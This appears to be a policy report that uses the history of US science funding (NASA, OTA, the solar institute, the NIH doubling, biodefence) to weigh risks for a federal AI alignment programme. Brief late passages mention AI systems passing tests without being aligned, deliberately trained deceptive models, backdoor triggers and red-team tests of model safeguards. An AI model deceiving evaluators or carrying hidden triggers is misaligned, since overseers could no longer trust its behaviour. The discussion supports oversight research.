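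One likely reason is that the White House still decided how much to ask Congress for. Over its first ten years NASA received about 95 per cent of what it requested. Under Eisenhower, the White House's budget office rejected the agency's plans for what would follow Mercury, its first programme to put people in space. NASA's budget grew rapidly only after President Kennedy, a Democrat, called for a Moon landing on 25 May 1961. The Soviets had put Yuri Gagarin into orbit six weeks earlier, so it is unclear how much the change of party contributed to the increase. Nobody can say how much Kennedy would have asked for without Gagarin's flight, or how Eisenhower would have responded to it.

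Most of what Congress and Eisenhower built lasted. Both chambers set up permanent committees on space in 1958, and the House committee also oversaw NSF and broader science policy. For the first time, Congress had professional staff trained in science and a group of members whose standing depended on the subject. By 1968 the presidency had changed hands twice and parties once. NSF's funding reached $500 million that year, then fell to $433 million the next.

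ARPA's basic research was less secure. Killian and his colleagues had persuaded Eisenhower that basic research was a form of military strength, so for some years almost any good science counted as relevant to defence. During the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to be much more closely connected to military needs, and ARPA's university laboratories for materials science moved to NSF. A later Congress could impose the same requirement on an alignment programme funded as a defence measure.

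### A foreign rival and a safety hazard

Sputnik may be a poor guide to alignment funding because a foreign rival makes spending popular, and a safety hazard may not. Killian's ideas and the education bills had stalled for years, and they succeeded once the country had a Soviet satellite to respond to. A space race is also easy to follow, since anyone could see which country had launched first and whose rocket had blown up. Progress in alignment is much harder to see because good behaviour in tests proves so little.

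Advocates of alignment research can point to a foreign rival, as AE Studio does with China. The events of 1958 suggest that this would help raise money, but that much of the money would go towards winning the race. The government spent its new funds mainly on rockets, missile work and training scientists, and very little on protecting people from the technology it was building. ARPA spent 40 to 50 per cent of its budget on missile defence for most of the 1960s, but that was to protect against Soviet weapons.

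NASA did, however, work hard to make its rockets reliable, because every failure was public and could kill astronauts. It kept records to check that contractors had followed each engineering decision, and it tried to predict what might go wrong. This safety work was essential to the rocket programme, and in that respect it resembled the alignment methods that AE Studio expects to pay for themselves. But NASA had no use for research on dangers that would not affect a mission, and an AI programme built around a race might likewise have little use for research on failures that appear only in much more capable systems.

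ARPA did run one programme that was closer to protection. Project Vela, which began around 1960, was a search for ways to detect nuclear explosions, so that governments could tell whether others were obeying a test ban. It funded a good deal of basic seismology and was closely tied to the negotiations that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The work had support at the highest level while presidents needed it for arms control. When interest in a complete test ban faded in the late 1960s, the research became less prominent, and by the early 1970s ARPA was considering whether to phase it out.

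## Science budgets under each party, and two programmes that a change of party cut

Most changes of party control happen without a shock like Sputnik. *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) compared federal science budgets under each party from 1980 to 2020. It found that science received more money, on average, when Republicans controlled the House of Representatives or the presidency.

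### The average record since 1980

Congress divides its yearly spending bills into accounts, each typically a paragraph of the law. Furnas and colleagues identified 171 accounts at 27 agencies that pay for science or research. They defined research broadly enough to include the Bureau of Labor Statistics as well as medical research and weapons development. For each account they recorded what the president requested, what the House and Senate committees proposed, and what Congress enacted. They left out emergency money, such as the 2009 stimulus.

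They then used regressions to estimate how much an account's funding differed under Republicans and Democrats, adjusting for the size of the federal budget. The average account received about $150 million more a year under a Republican House and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate had no clear effect, probably because ending debate there takes 60 votes.

These estimates are rough. When Furnas and colleagues added more controls, including unemployment, the deficit and election years, the differences stayed about as large but were no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. The House changed hands only four times in the 40 years studied, so there are few independent comparisons. A difference of $150 million for each of 171 accounts would come to about $26 billion a year, which is a lot to attribute to party control when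 the total ranged from $120 billion to $225 billion in 2021 dollars. Furnas and colleagues warn against emphasizing the size of the estimates, and they describe an association rather than an effect.

The researchers don't know why the difference exists. Democrats may have more competing uses for the money, such as health care and education. Or Republicans may like research spending because so much of it goes to private firms through contracts. Grants made up only 7 to 24 per cent of science appropriations for most of the period. If contracts are the reason, Republicans might support university grants for alignment less than the average suggests.

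The pattern also varied by agency. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, clearly received more under Republican Houses and Republican presidents. Defence research accounts each received over $1 billion more under Republican presidents. NSF seems to have received a little more under Republican Houses. But research at the Energy Department tended to receive less under Republican Houses, and research at the Commerce Department, which now houses the AI testing centre, received less under Republican presidents. The evidence for these last differences is weak, and several of them could easily be accidents of timing.

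None of this is much evidence about any particular field. Furnas and colleagues examined a separate set of grants, made by 103 federal funders between 1952 and 2019, and found that each broad field's share stayed about the same whichever party controlled Congress. But their analysis counts all of computing as one field, so a $100 million alignment programme could start or end without visibly changing the results.

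The budget data also stop in 2020, and Furnas and colleagues say that past support does not guarantee future support. A January 2026 survey of 5,111 adults by Pew Research Center (2026) found that Republicans had become less confident in scientists, while Democrats' views had changed little. Supporters of both parties still broadly agreed that America should lead the world in science. The Trump administration's proposal to cut NSF's budget by more than half for 2027 also looks unlike the older pattern.

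### Solar research in 1981

Even before 2020, average science funding could rise while an individual programme collapsed. The Solar Energy Research Institute in Golden, Colorado, for example, lost most of its budget within about a year of a change of president.

The oil crisis of 1973 led to the institute's creation. President Gerald Ford, a Republican, signed the law that created it in 1974, and it opened in July 1977 under President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat. Carter promoted solar energy. He visited Golden in May 1978 to celebrate Sun Day, a new holiday, and later set a national goal of 20 per cent solar energy by 2000. The institute's second director, Denis Hayes, had been the national coordinator of the first Earth Day.

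By 1980 the institute had a budget of $130 million and nearly 1,000 staff, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Laboratory History* (the institute has changed its name twice since). President Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 and cut the institute to less than $30 million and 450 people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar research facility gets new lease on life*, from November 1981, reported a smaller cut, from $103 million to $50 million and from 970 staff to 650, with more reductions expected. The two accounts are probably compatible if the November figures describe a cut still under way. Hayes lost his job in the spring or summer of 1981. He later told REVE, a wind industry news site, that the government had also ended all the institute's contracts with universities.

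The rest of the federal solar programme shrank too. Reagan proposed cutting it from $576 million in 1981 to $193 million in 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will solar research survive new cutbacks?* His budget would have ended work on drawing heat from the ocean, and cut funding for wind turbines by 76 per cent and for solar cells by 60 per cent.

The administration argued that the government should pay only for long-term, high-risk research and leave the rest to industry. Hayes called the cuts "open war on solar energy". But some people in the solar business had their own complaints about federal programmes. Homes built under a federal demonstration law were expensive and performed badly, which hurt solar energy's reputation. Many experts also thought some of the larger projects were badly conceived, and a careful reviewer might have ended several of those projects in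 any year. Cutting a research institute by half or more in its fifth year is harder to defend, because scientists who leave take their knowledge with them.

The institute nearly closed. Chuck Kutscher, an engineer who worked there for 40 years, recalls in an opinion piece that local businessmen saved it because they valued it as an employer (Kutscher, 2026). He names Joe Coors, of the brewing family, who was also a prominent Reagan supporter. In the autumn the Energy Department released $9.5 million, left over from earlier appropriations, for a permanent building. Supporters in Congress then kept the institute open by writing money for it into spending bills.

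The layoffs hit people working on demonstration projects hardest, and the remaining research went fairly well. In 1983 the institute's scientists made a silicon solar cell with a record efficiency of 18 per cent. A year later they developed the first practical multijunction cell, which stacks several materials to capture more of the sunlight. It became the basis of the cells that power satellites. After eight years of declining federal support, the institute had a budget of $58 million and was looking to NASA and the Pentagon for extra work, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. Solar power is a fair example for AE Studio's case for early public investment, but the American government cut that investment by about two-thirds after only a few years, and nobody knows how much sooner solar power would have become cheap without the cut.

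The change of president is a good explanation for how suddenly the cuts came and which programmes suffered most, but not for the long decline that followed. Democrats still controlled the House in 1981, so the cuts needed votes from both parties. Support for energy research was also weakening more generally. Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2011) shows that money for nuclear power, fossil fuels and energy efficiency also fell sharply in the early 1980s. Total energy research funding did not reach its lowest point until the late 1990s, under President Bill Clinton, a Democrat (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Oil became much cheaper during the 1980s, which made the original problem seem less urgent, but the worst of the institute's cuts came before most of that fall in price.

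Republicans after Reagan were divided over the institute. President George H. W. Bush made it a national laboratory in 1991. In 1995 a Republican Congress cut its budget by 30 per cent and eliminated more than 225 jobs. President George W. Bush reversed a round of layoffs in 2006, just before he visited. In May 2025 the laboratory dismissed 114 people, which The Colorado Sun (2025) linked to the Trump administration's research cuts. The Energy Department removed "renewable energy" from the laboratory's name that December, and the administration later proposed to cut its budget by 52 per cent for fiscal 2027. According to Kutscher, money that Congress had appropriated was also reaching the laboratory late.

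### Congress closes its own technical advisers

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. A Democratic Congress passed the law creating it in 1972, and Richard Nixon, a Republican president, signed it. Many members felt they depended too heavily on executive-branch experts, who tended to favour their own programmes. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from each chamber supervised the office. The OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers over two decades.

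According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office had a budget of $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, a little below its 1992 peak after adjusting for inflation. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, but contractors and temporary workers brought the total to nearly 200. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, and their leaders soon announced they would close the office.

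Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of Congress's own spending bill, argued mainly that OTA duplicated other agencies. The Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, both had scientists, and lawmakers could ask the National Academy of Sciences. Packard admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but wanted to show voters that Congress was willing to shrink itself.

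Other critics said the office was too slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, later complained that many arrived after Congress had decided. Late reports were a serious fault in an office that existed to inform legislation, though a shorter report can also be useless if it is wrong.

Some conservatives also thought OTA was biased, and particularly resented its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of the office of putting discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis, though it praised OTA's quality controls in the same paper. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, said years later that the technology clearly wouldn't work as claimed and that OTA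 had merely said so. OTA's negative report on a president's favourite weapon made it lasting enemies, and researchers who find that a politically favoured AI system can't be trusted may have the same trouble.

Some Republicans also defended OTA. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed to move it into the Library of Congress with a budget of $15 million. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, supported the plan because it cut costs while keeping OTA's function. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, pointed out that the spending bill was already $26 million below its limit, which was more than OTA's budget. Packard replied that Houghton's plan would take $16.5 million from the library and prevent it from cataloguing a quarter of its new holdings.

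The House first rejected the plan to rescue the Office of Technology Assessment by 213 to 214, but Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The leaders agreed to a second vote. The next day, 22 June 1995, the House approved the plan by 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record, with about 30 Republicans in favour.

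OTA closed anyway. The Senate set aside a similar attempt to save it by 54 votes to 45, and the negotiators reconciling the House and Senate bills removed the money in July. They agreed with Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that the office was "a luxury", according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). A majority of the House had voted to save OTA only a month earlier, but few members would defeat a $2 billion bill over a $15 million item. This reluctance can protect a small programme inside a large bill, but it can also prevent the programme's rescue once negotiators have removed it.

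### The attempts to reopen it

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by appropriating money for it. Holt tried to revive the office with bills in 2001 and 2003 and amendments in 2011 and 2014. In 2016 the House rejected $2.5 million for it by 179 votes to 223. In 2019 a Democratic House approved $6 million, but the final law left the money out.

Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress from 2007 to 2010 but did not revive OTA. In 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee decided against a separate office because money was tight. By then the auditor, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had begun to do some of OTA's work, so OTA's supporters also had to justify having a second office. Congress did revive the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures. It had also defunded that body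 in 1995, and reopened it in 2009 with $1.5 million. A research group would have broken up during those 14 years.

GAO began assessing technology in 2002 with a pilot study on fingerprints and other ways of identifying people at the border, using up to $500,000 that Congress had set aside. It received $2.5 million for technology assessment in fiscal 2008. In 2019, as Congress had directed while Republicans controlled it, GAO formed a science and technology team of 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and it had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

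GAO is only a partial replacement for OTA. Its working habits come from auditing, and critics have said that its reports offer fewer policy options than OTA's did. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, an article by an advocacy group, warned that proposed cuts could eliminate technology assessment at GAO. Congress instead kept GAO's appropriation at $811.9 million in both 2025 and 2026. GAO still expected its total workforce to fall from 3,556 to 3,210 by 2027, but it listed emerging science and technology among its five priorities.

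### Why small programmes are easy to end

Average science spending can be high even when programmes are suddenly cut, because the programmes that disappear are often too small to affect the average. Adjusted for inflation, OTA's last full budget was at most about 0.03 per cent of the science spending that Furnas and colleagues counted, so a Congress could close it and increase science spending in the same year. Large budgets also have more defenders. Medical research money goes to universities and hospitals all over the country, and defence research money goes to contractors in many congressional districts.

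Ending a small programme saves little money, so the political message may matter more than the savings. OTA's closure let Republicans say they had cut Congress before asking others to make sacrifices. The solar cuts saved more, but they also marked a clear break with Carter. Both programmes began with bipartisan support and later became associated with one side because of who promoted them or what they published. An alignment programme that passes with votes from both parties in 2027 could gain a partisan reputation in the same way.

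The solar institute probably survived because, unlike OTA, it had a local economy that depended on it. Local businessmen could ask a Republican administration to keep jobs in Colorado without having to defend solar energy. OTA served members of Congress, and once the new leaders decided they didn't need its advice, there were few voters to speak for it. Local support for university alignment grants would fall somewhere between the two. The grants could reach many states, but $100 million a year spread over dozens of universities would be a minor source of income for each, and a dean might not spend much effort defending it.

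These two cases cannot show how often small programmes are cut after an election, because they are well known for having been cut. Many others must have survived changes of party without anyone writing about them. A Democratic majority could just as easily end a programme that it associated with Trump, and the Democrats who later controlled Congress did not reopen OTA.

One possible defence is to put the work inside a larger agency that both parties need, as Congress did with technology assessment at GAO. The work is then harder to single out for cuts, and a general budget freeze may hurt it without ending it. However, the agency's leaders can move staff and money to other subjects without a vote in Congress. Alignment researchers at NSF would have to compete with the rest of computer science for funding every year, and a programme could lose much of its money while still being listed in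 the budget.

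## The doubling of medical research budgets and the biodefence money after 2001

The solar institute and the Office of Technology Assessment got into trouble when politicians took their money away, but medical research had difficulties after both parties agreed to increase its funding very quickly. They doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between fiscal 1998 and 2003. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, they also raised spending on defence against biological weapons, which grew about fortyfold at one NIH institute. Neither increase met much political resistance. The difficulties came from how fast the money arrived and, for NIH as a whole, how suddenly the growth stopped.

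### Five years of growth and twelve of decline

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, trace the doubling of NIH's budget to a bipartisan coalition in Congress that pressed the Clinton administration for more research money in 1998. By their account, the coalition wanted to double the budget over ten years, and the administration chose five. Republicans later took credit in a budget chart headed *GOP Delivers on Promise*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*, NIH had almost no critics, patient groups brought in celebrities who had the disease in question to testify, and legislators offended nobody by voting for health research.

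The presidency changed hands when the doubling was half complete. Hollon reported in *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum* that Congress approved another 14 per cent increase on 15 December 2000 and that President-elect George W. Bush had backed the effort during his campaign. His administration completed the doubling in 2003, then held the budget almost flat.

The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The last column adjusts for the cost of biomedical research, which has usually risen faster than other prices.

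| Fiscal year | NIH budget | Change on previous year | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | +7.3% | 29.9 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | +14.3% | 33.1 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | +14.1% | 36.5 |
| 2001 | 20.5 | +14.7% | 40.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | +14.0% | 44.6 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | +16.5% | 50.2 |
| 2004 | 28.0 | +3.2% | 50.0 |
| 2005 | 28.6 | +2.0% | 49.1 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | 46.8 |
| 2007 | 29.2 | +2.2% | 46.1 |
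| 2015 | 30.3 | +0.6% | 39.0 |
| 2023 | 47.7 | +5.5% | 49.4 |
| 2026 | 47.5 | +1.0% | 45.1 |

NIH's purchasing power rose by about two-thirds between 1998 and 2003, then fell in almost every year until 2015. By then NIH had lost more than half of the gain, although it could still pay for 30 per cent more research than in 1998. Eight years of larger budget increases brought its purchasing power close to the 2003 peak, but it has not reached that level since.

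Party control explains little of this. The growth began under a Democratic president and a Republican Congress and continued under a Republican president. The freeze began while Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Democrats won Congress in November 2006, but NIH's regular budgets for 2008 to 2010 rose by only 1.5 to 3.2 per cent a year, not quite enough to keep up with costs. Congress also gave NIH a one-time sum of more than $10 billion in the 2009 stimulus law. Steady growth returned in fiscal 2016, under a Republican Congress and a Democratic president.

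An agency of this size is also hard to cut. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested 40.6 per cent less for NIH than it had received the year before, but a Republican Congress gave it 1 per cent more. NIH grants support research by more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 hospitals, universities and other institutions.

Physical scientists tried to repeat the doubling and failed. In 2006 Bush proposed to double basic research spending over ten years at NSF, the Energy Department's science programmes and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress, which Democrats controlled from January 2007, authorized larger budgets but did not appropriate the money. Freeman and Van Reenen blame partisan disagreements and more pressing claims on the budget. Federal research spending fell after inflation, even though the proposal had support from the president and an influential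 National Academy of Sciences report, as well as a signed authorization.

### Why a doubled budget bought fewer grants

Most academic biologists depend on one kind of NIH grant, the R01, which lets a scientist run a laboratory. In 1998 NIH received 20,483 applications for R01s and similar grants and funded 6,327 of them, or 31 per cent. These totals combine Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for new and previously funded applicants. The success rate was still 30 per cent in 2003, but by 2006 it had fallen to 21 per cent, with 6,061 awards from 29,221 applications. NIH had twice as much money as in 1998, before adjusting for inflation, but made fewer of these awards. First-time applicants had the lowest success rate, 14.7 per cent.

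Part of the explanation is that grants had become bigger. The average new award rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006. NIH was also supporting about 46,800 research grants of all kinds, up from 33,700 in 1998, and had to keep paying for those from earlier years.

A small example shows how these commitments cause a squeeze. A hypothetical agency awards four-year grants of $1 million a year each. Its annual budget starts at $400 million and grows by $80 million a year until it has doubled. In the first year 400 scientists apply, and the number rises by 60 a year as funded laboratories train new researchers. These researchers keep arriving after the budget stops growing.

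| Year | Budget ($ million) | Cost of grants already running ($ million) | New grants | Applicants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| 1 | 480 | 300 | 180 | 460 | 39% |
| 2 | 560 | 380 | 180 | 520 | 35% |
| 3 | 640 | 460 | 180 | 580 | 31% |
| 4 | 720 | 540 | 180 | 640 | 28% |
| 5 | 800 | 540 | 260 | 700 | 37% |
| 6 | 800 | 620 | 180 | 760 | 24% |
| 7 | 800 | 620 | 180 | 820 | 22% |
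| 8 | 800 | 620 | 180 | 880 | 20% |

The agency can replace every grant that has just ended, and each extra $1 million pays for one more. In year six the extra money stops, and new grants fall from 260 to 180 although the budget has not shrunk. By year eight an applicant has a 20 per cent chance of winning a grant, which is lower than before the doubling started. If inflation raises the cost of every grant by 3 per cent a year after year five, the agency can afford only about 157 new ones in year six. If the agency had doubled its budget over ten years, as the coalition in Congress reportedly wanted for NIH, new grants would have fallen by half as much when growth ended, from 220 to 180.

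Scientists responded to the lower odds by writing more proposals. The average number of submissions for each new NIH award rose from 1.6 in 1997 to 2.1 in 2007, and the share of winners who succeeded at the first attempt fell from 55 to 28 per cent. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which each scientist wants one grant but may submit two proposals. If a grant is worth V, writing a proposal takes effort worth c, and each proposal succeeds with probability p, then a second proposal is worthwhile when p(1 − p)V is greater than c. If V is ten times c, this holds when p is between about 11 and 89 per cent. A strong scientist with a 95 per cent chance therefore writes one proposal, but writes two if tighter budgets cut that chance to 80 per cent, which leaves less time for research and for reviewing other people's proposals.

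### The cost to young researchers

Freeman and Van Reenen explain why young people suffered most using a formula from the economics of investment: K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t − 1). K is the number of active researchers, I is the number of newly trained researchers, and δ is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five equal yearly steps, it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year, so people who start a doctorate near the end of the boom will finish when there are far fewer new jobs.

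The actual changes were less extreme. During the doubling, the number of biology postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who work temporarily in someone else's laboratory) grew by 18 per cent, and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13 per cent. Both groups then practically stopped growing. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of those in the 2000s to get academic research posts.

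They blame the doubling for only part of this. The average age of scientists receiving their first R01 rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005, and much of that rise came before 1998. But they criticize NIH for not using its billions of new dollars to improve young scientists' prospects. They recommend choosing a younger applicant over an equally good older one, because the younger one will have more years to use what they learn from the project. They also suggest that universities put part of each grant into a reserve to support laboratories when federal budgets stop growing.

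It is hard to say how much science the extra money produced. The number of American biomedical publications grew at about the same rate after 1999 as before. A study that Freeman and Van Reenen cite compared scientists who had just won an NIH grant with those who had just missed one, and found only a small difference in how much they later published. But many of those who missed a grant presumably found money elsewhere, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality. Freeman and Van Reenen think NIH would probably have got more research if it had increased its budget more slowly.

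They argue that disruption rises faster than the speed of expansion. If disruption grows with the square of the number of laboratories opened each year, opening ten a year for five years causes 5 × 10², or 500, units of disruption. Opening five a year for ten years creates the same 50 laboratories with 250 units. The speed at which a new field such as alignment can absorb money is therefore as important as the amount it gets.

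Advocates may still have good reason to take the money quickly. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology), Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better than a gradual one. No Congress can guarantee what the next will spend. A ten-year plan that began in 1998 would have needed large increases through a recession and two wars, and NIH might never have reached its target. The rapid doubling led to waste, but NIH's budget in 2015 was still considerably larger, after inflation, than in 1998.

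### Biodefence money after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people. With support from both parties, the Bush administration decided to pay for new vaccines and treatments against biological weapons. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH.

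According to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), the institute's biodefence budget rose from $42 million in fiscal 2001 to $187 million in 2002, $1,162 million in 2003 and $1,600 million in 2004. NIH received another $371 million in 2003 for biodefence buildings. The institute's biodefence budget then levelled off, with an estimated $1,664 million for 2006. The money also helped Congress keep its earlier promise to double NIH's budget. Without about $1.5 billion for biodefence, NIH's 2003 budget would have been roughly 1.9 times its 1998 level.

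NIAID could spend so much so soon because it already had staff, review panels and a community of microbiologists to fund. In February 2002 it began asking groups of experts what to study, and used their advice to write a strategic plan and two research agendas. NIAID says the administration had already decided that the money would go to NIH, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and that the Pentagon or Homeland Security might have given less of it to university scientists. Which agency gets the money could also matter a good deal to alignment researchers.

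### Relabelled research and the letter of 2005

On 4 March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists accused NIH, in an open letter in Science, of moving money from serious public health problems to unlikely ones. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organized the letter. The signatories compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned a priority bioweapons agent had risen from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen from 627 to 457, and grants for model organisms, the well-studied microbes biologists use to learn how cells work, had fallen from 490 to 289. John Dudley Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own scientists made similar criticisms.

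NIAID replied within two weeks that the biodefence money was additional and that the count was wrong. The signatories had covered only four review panels, while 21 panels in 2000 and 30 in 2004 had reviewed the relevant applications in bacterial physiology. Their second period was also eight months shorter than their first. By NIAID's figures, its non-biodefence budget grew by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2005. The number of non-biodefence research project grants rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005.

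Slides that NIH (2005) prepared for a meeting that May support the signatories' claim that basic microbiologists were finding it harder to get grants. Applications approved by the panels for microbial physiology and genetics, including their special sessions, led to 119 grants in 2000, 131 in 2003 and only 86 in 2004. But most of this money came from a different institute, the one for general medical sciences, and the drop came just after the doubling ended. NIH blamed the end of the doubling, which seems more likely than biodefence to have been the main reason.

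NIAID acknowledged in its defence that before 2003 it had paid for studies of anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget. It then moved many of these studies to the biodefence budget, which left room for other grants. The move made biodefence appear to grow more than it did, and may account for some of the decline that the signatories counted elsewhere. NIAID's list of biodefence subjects also included drug-resistant tuberculosis, influenza and food poisoning. Its spending on salmonella research rose by 270 per cent between 2000 and 2004.

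Much of this work was useful, and salmonella research can help patients whichever budget pays for it, but Congress had provided the money to prepare for attacks. If Congress quickly creates a large alignment programme, officials and professors will have the same incentive to move existing work into it. Official alignment spending would then grow without much new work on controlling highly capable systems.

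### Project BioShield

Research alone does not produce a stockpile of vaccines, and drug companies saw little commercial reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 let the government promise to buy such products up to eight years before delivery. Before passing the act, Congress had already appropriated $5.593 billion for these purchases over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*.

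The government awarded the first contract in November 2004, agreeing to pay VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. It cancelled the order in December 2006 after VaxGen missed a contract deadline. The act had originally allowed payment only after a company delivered a substantial part of its order. This limited the public's losses, but the company had to finance development itself. In 2006, Congress allowed the government to pay up to half the price as a company reached agreed milestones.

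By May 2011 the government had committed about $2.56 billion to other products. It ordered nearly 29 million doses of the existing anthrax vaccine for $691 million and 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for $505 million. It also ordered a smallpox drug, a botulism antitoxin, two anthrax treatments and medicines for radiation exposure. The Food and Drug Administration had not yet approved five of these products. The stockpile also needs regular replacement. GAO's *Project Bioshield* noted that some of the anthrax vaccine already in the stockpile would start to expire in 2008.

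By 2011, after both Congress and the presidency had changed parties, nearly three-quarters of the ten-year appropriation was still reserved for its original purpose or had been spent on it. Congress had removed the other $1.461 billion. Most of that went to developing other countermeasures, with $304 million going to basic research at NIAID and $137 million to preparations for pandemic influenza. Advance funding of this kind would suit doctoral students and long experiments in alignment better than yearly appropriations do.

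The promise to buy a finished product would be harder to copy for AI alignment. A vaccine buyer can specify the number of doses and test whether they produce antibodies. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for an aligned AI system, because a system could pass the tests without being aligned.

### More laboratories and more chances of an accident

Scientists who work with anthrax, plague or Ebola need sealed laboratories, and the new money paid for many of these laboratories. GAO told Congress in 2007 that the number at the highest level of containment had grown from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. Federal agencies, universities, states and private companies were all building high-containment laboratories, and nobody was responsible for deciding how many the country needed.

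In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), GAO recommended that the president's national security adviser choose one body to count the country's high-containment laboratories, estimate their combined risk and set national standards for building and running them. The White House did not comment on the draft, and its national security staff disagreed with the recommendation when they replied in 2012. Federal agencies did adopt some of GAO's smaller proposals, such as a clearer definition of when a worker has been exposed to a dangerous microbe. GAO's second *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that there were more laboratories than in 2009 and that still no agency knew how many the country needed.

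The White House science office did not accept that expansion had increased the overall risk. *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes GAO's reply that each laboratory may be as safe as before while the chance of an accident somewhere in the country rises. If every laboratory had a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, for example, the chance of at least one accident would be about 5 per cent with 5 laboratories and 14 per cent with 15. GAO was right about the arithmetic, but neither side had a reliable estimate of the risk at each laboratory, and better vaccines might save more lives than are lost in accidents.

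Laboratory staff may also misuse the pathogens they work with. According to a 2009 GAO account, the FBI alleged in August 2008 that a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland had carried out the anthrax attacks alone. The scientist, Bruce Ivins, had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. If the FBI was right, an employee of an American biodefence laboratory carried out the attacks that persuaded Congress to spend billions more on biodefence.

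Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee that reviewed the FBI's science found that the spores in the letters were genetically similar to those in a flask Ivins controlled, but that the science alone could not establish where they came from. Some of his colleagues never believed he was guilty. The case explains why GAO and others worried about giving many more people access to dangerous microbes, but it does not prove that the later expansion made another attack more likely.

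Alignment research has a similar problem, because researchers sometimes train models to deceive people so that they can study how deception develops and how to detect it. A small deceptive model in a university laboratory is unlikely to hurt anyone. But a large programme could fund hundreds of such projects on increasingly capable systems, and some of the methods could help people who want to build harmful systems. NSF could require grantees to report and secure this work from the first call for proposals, so that it doesn't have to track down hundreds of projects later.

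## The federal AI testing centre under Biden and Trump

The federal centre that tests advanced AI models has been through a change of president. The Commerce Department founded it as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in late 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

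The centre's staff test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. They might give it a practice computer network to break into, or try to trick it into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, says this takes more than a fixed list of questions. A model's score depends partly on the software around it, so testers have to try several arrangements to see its full ability. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

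Most of this work is not alignment research. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't show what goals the model has or how to change them. But testing and alignment research overlap. Nobody yet has a reliable test for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, so developing one is a research problem. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

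### A new name and a narrower mission

In February 2025, early in Trump's second term, Axios reported that the administration was targeting the centre in mass firings of probationary employees, who are recent hires with little job protection. Most of the centre's staff were probationary because the office was so new. It was unclear whether officials objected to the centre's work or had simply picked the people who were easiest to dismiss. A week earlier, at a summit in Paris to which the centre's staff were not invited, Vice President JD Vance had said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

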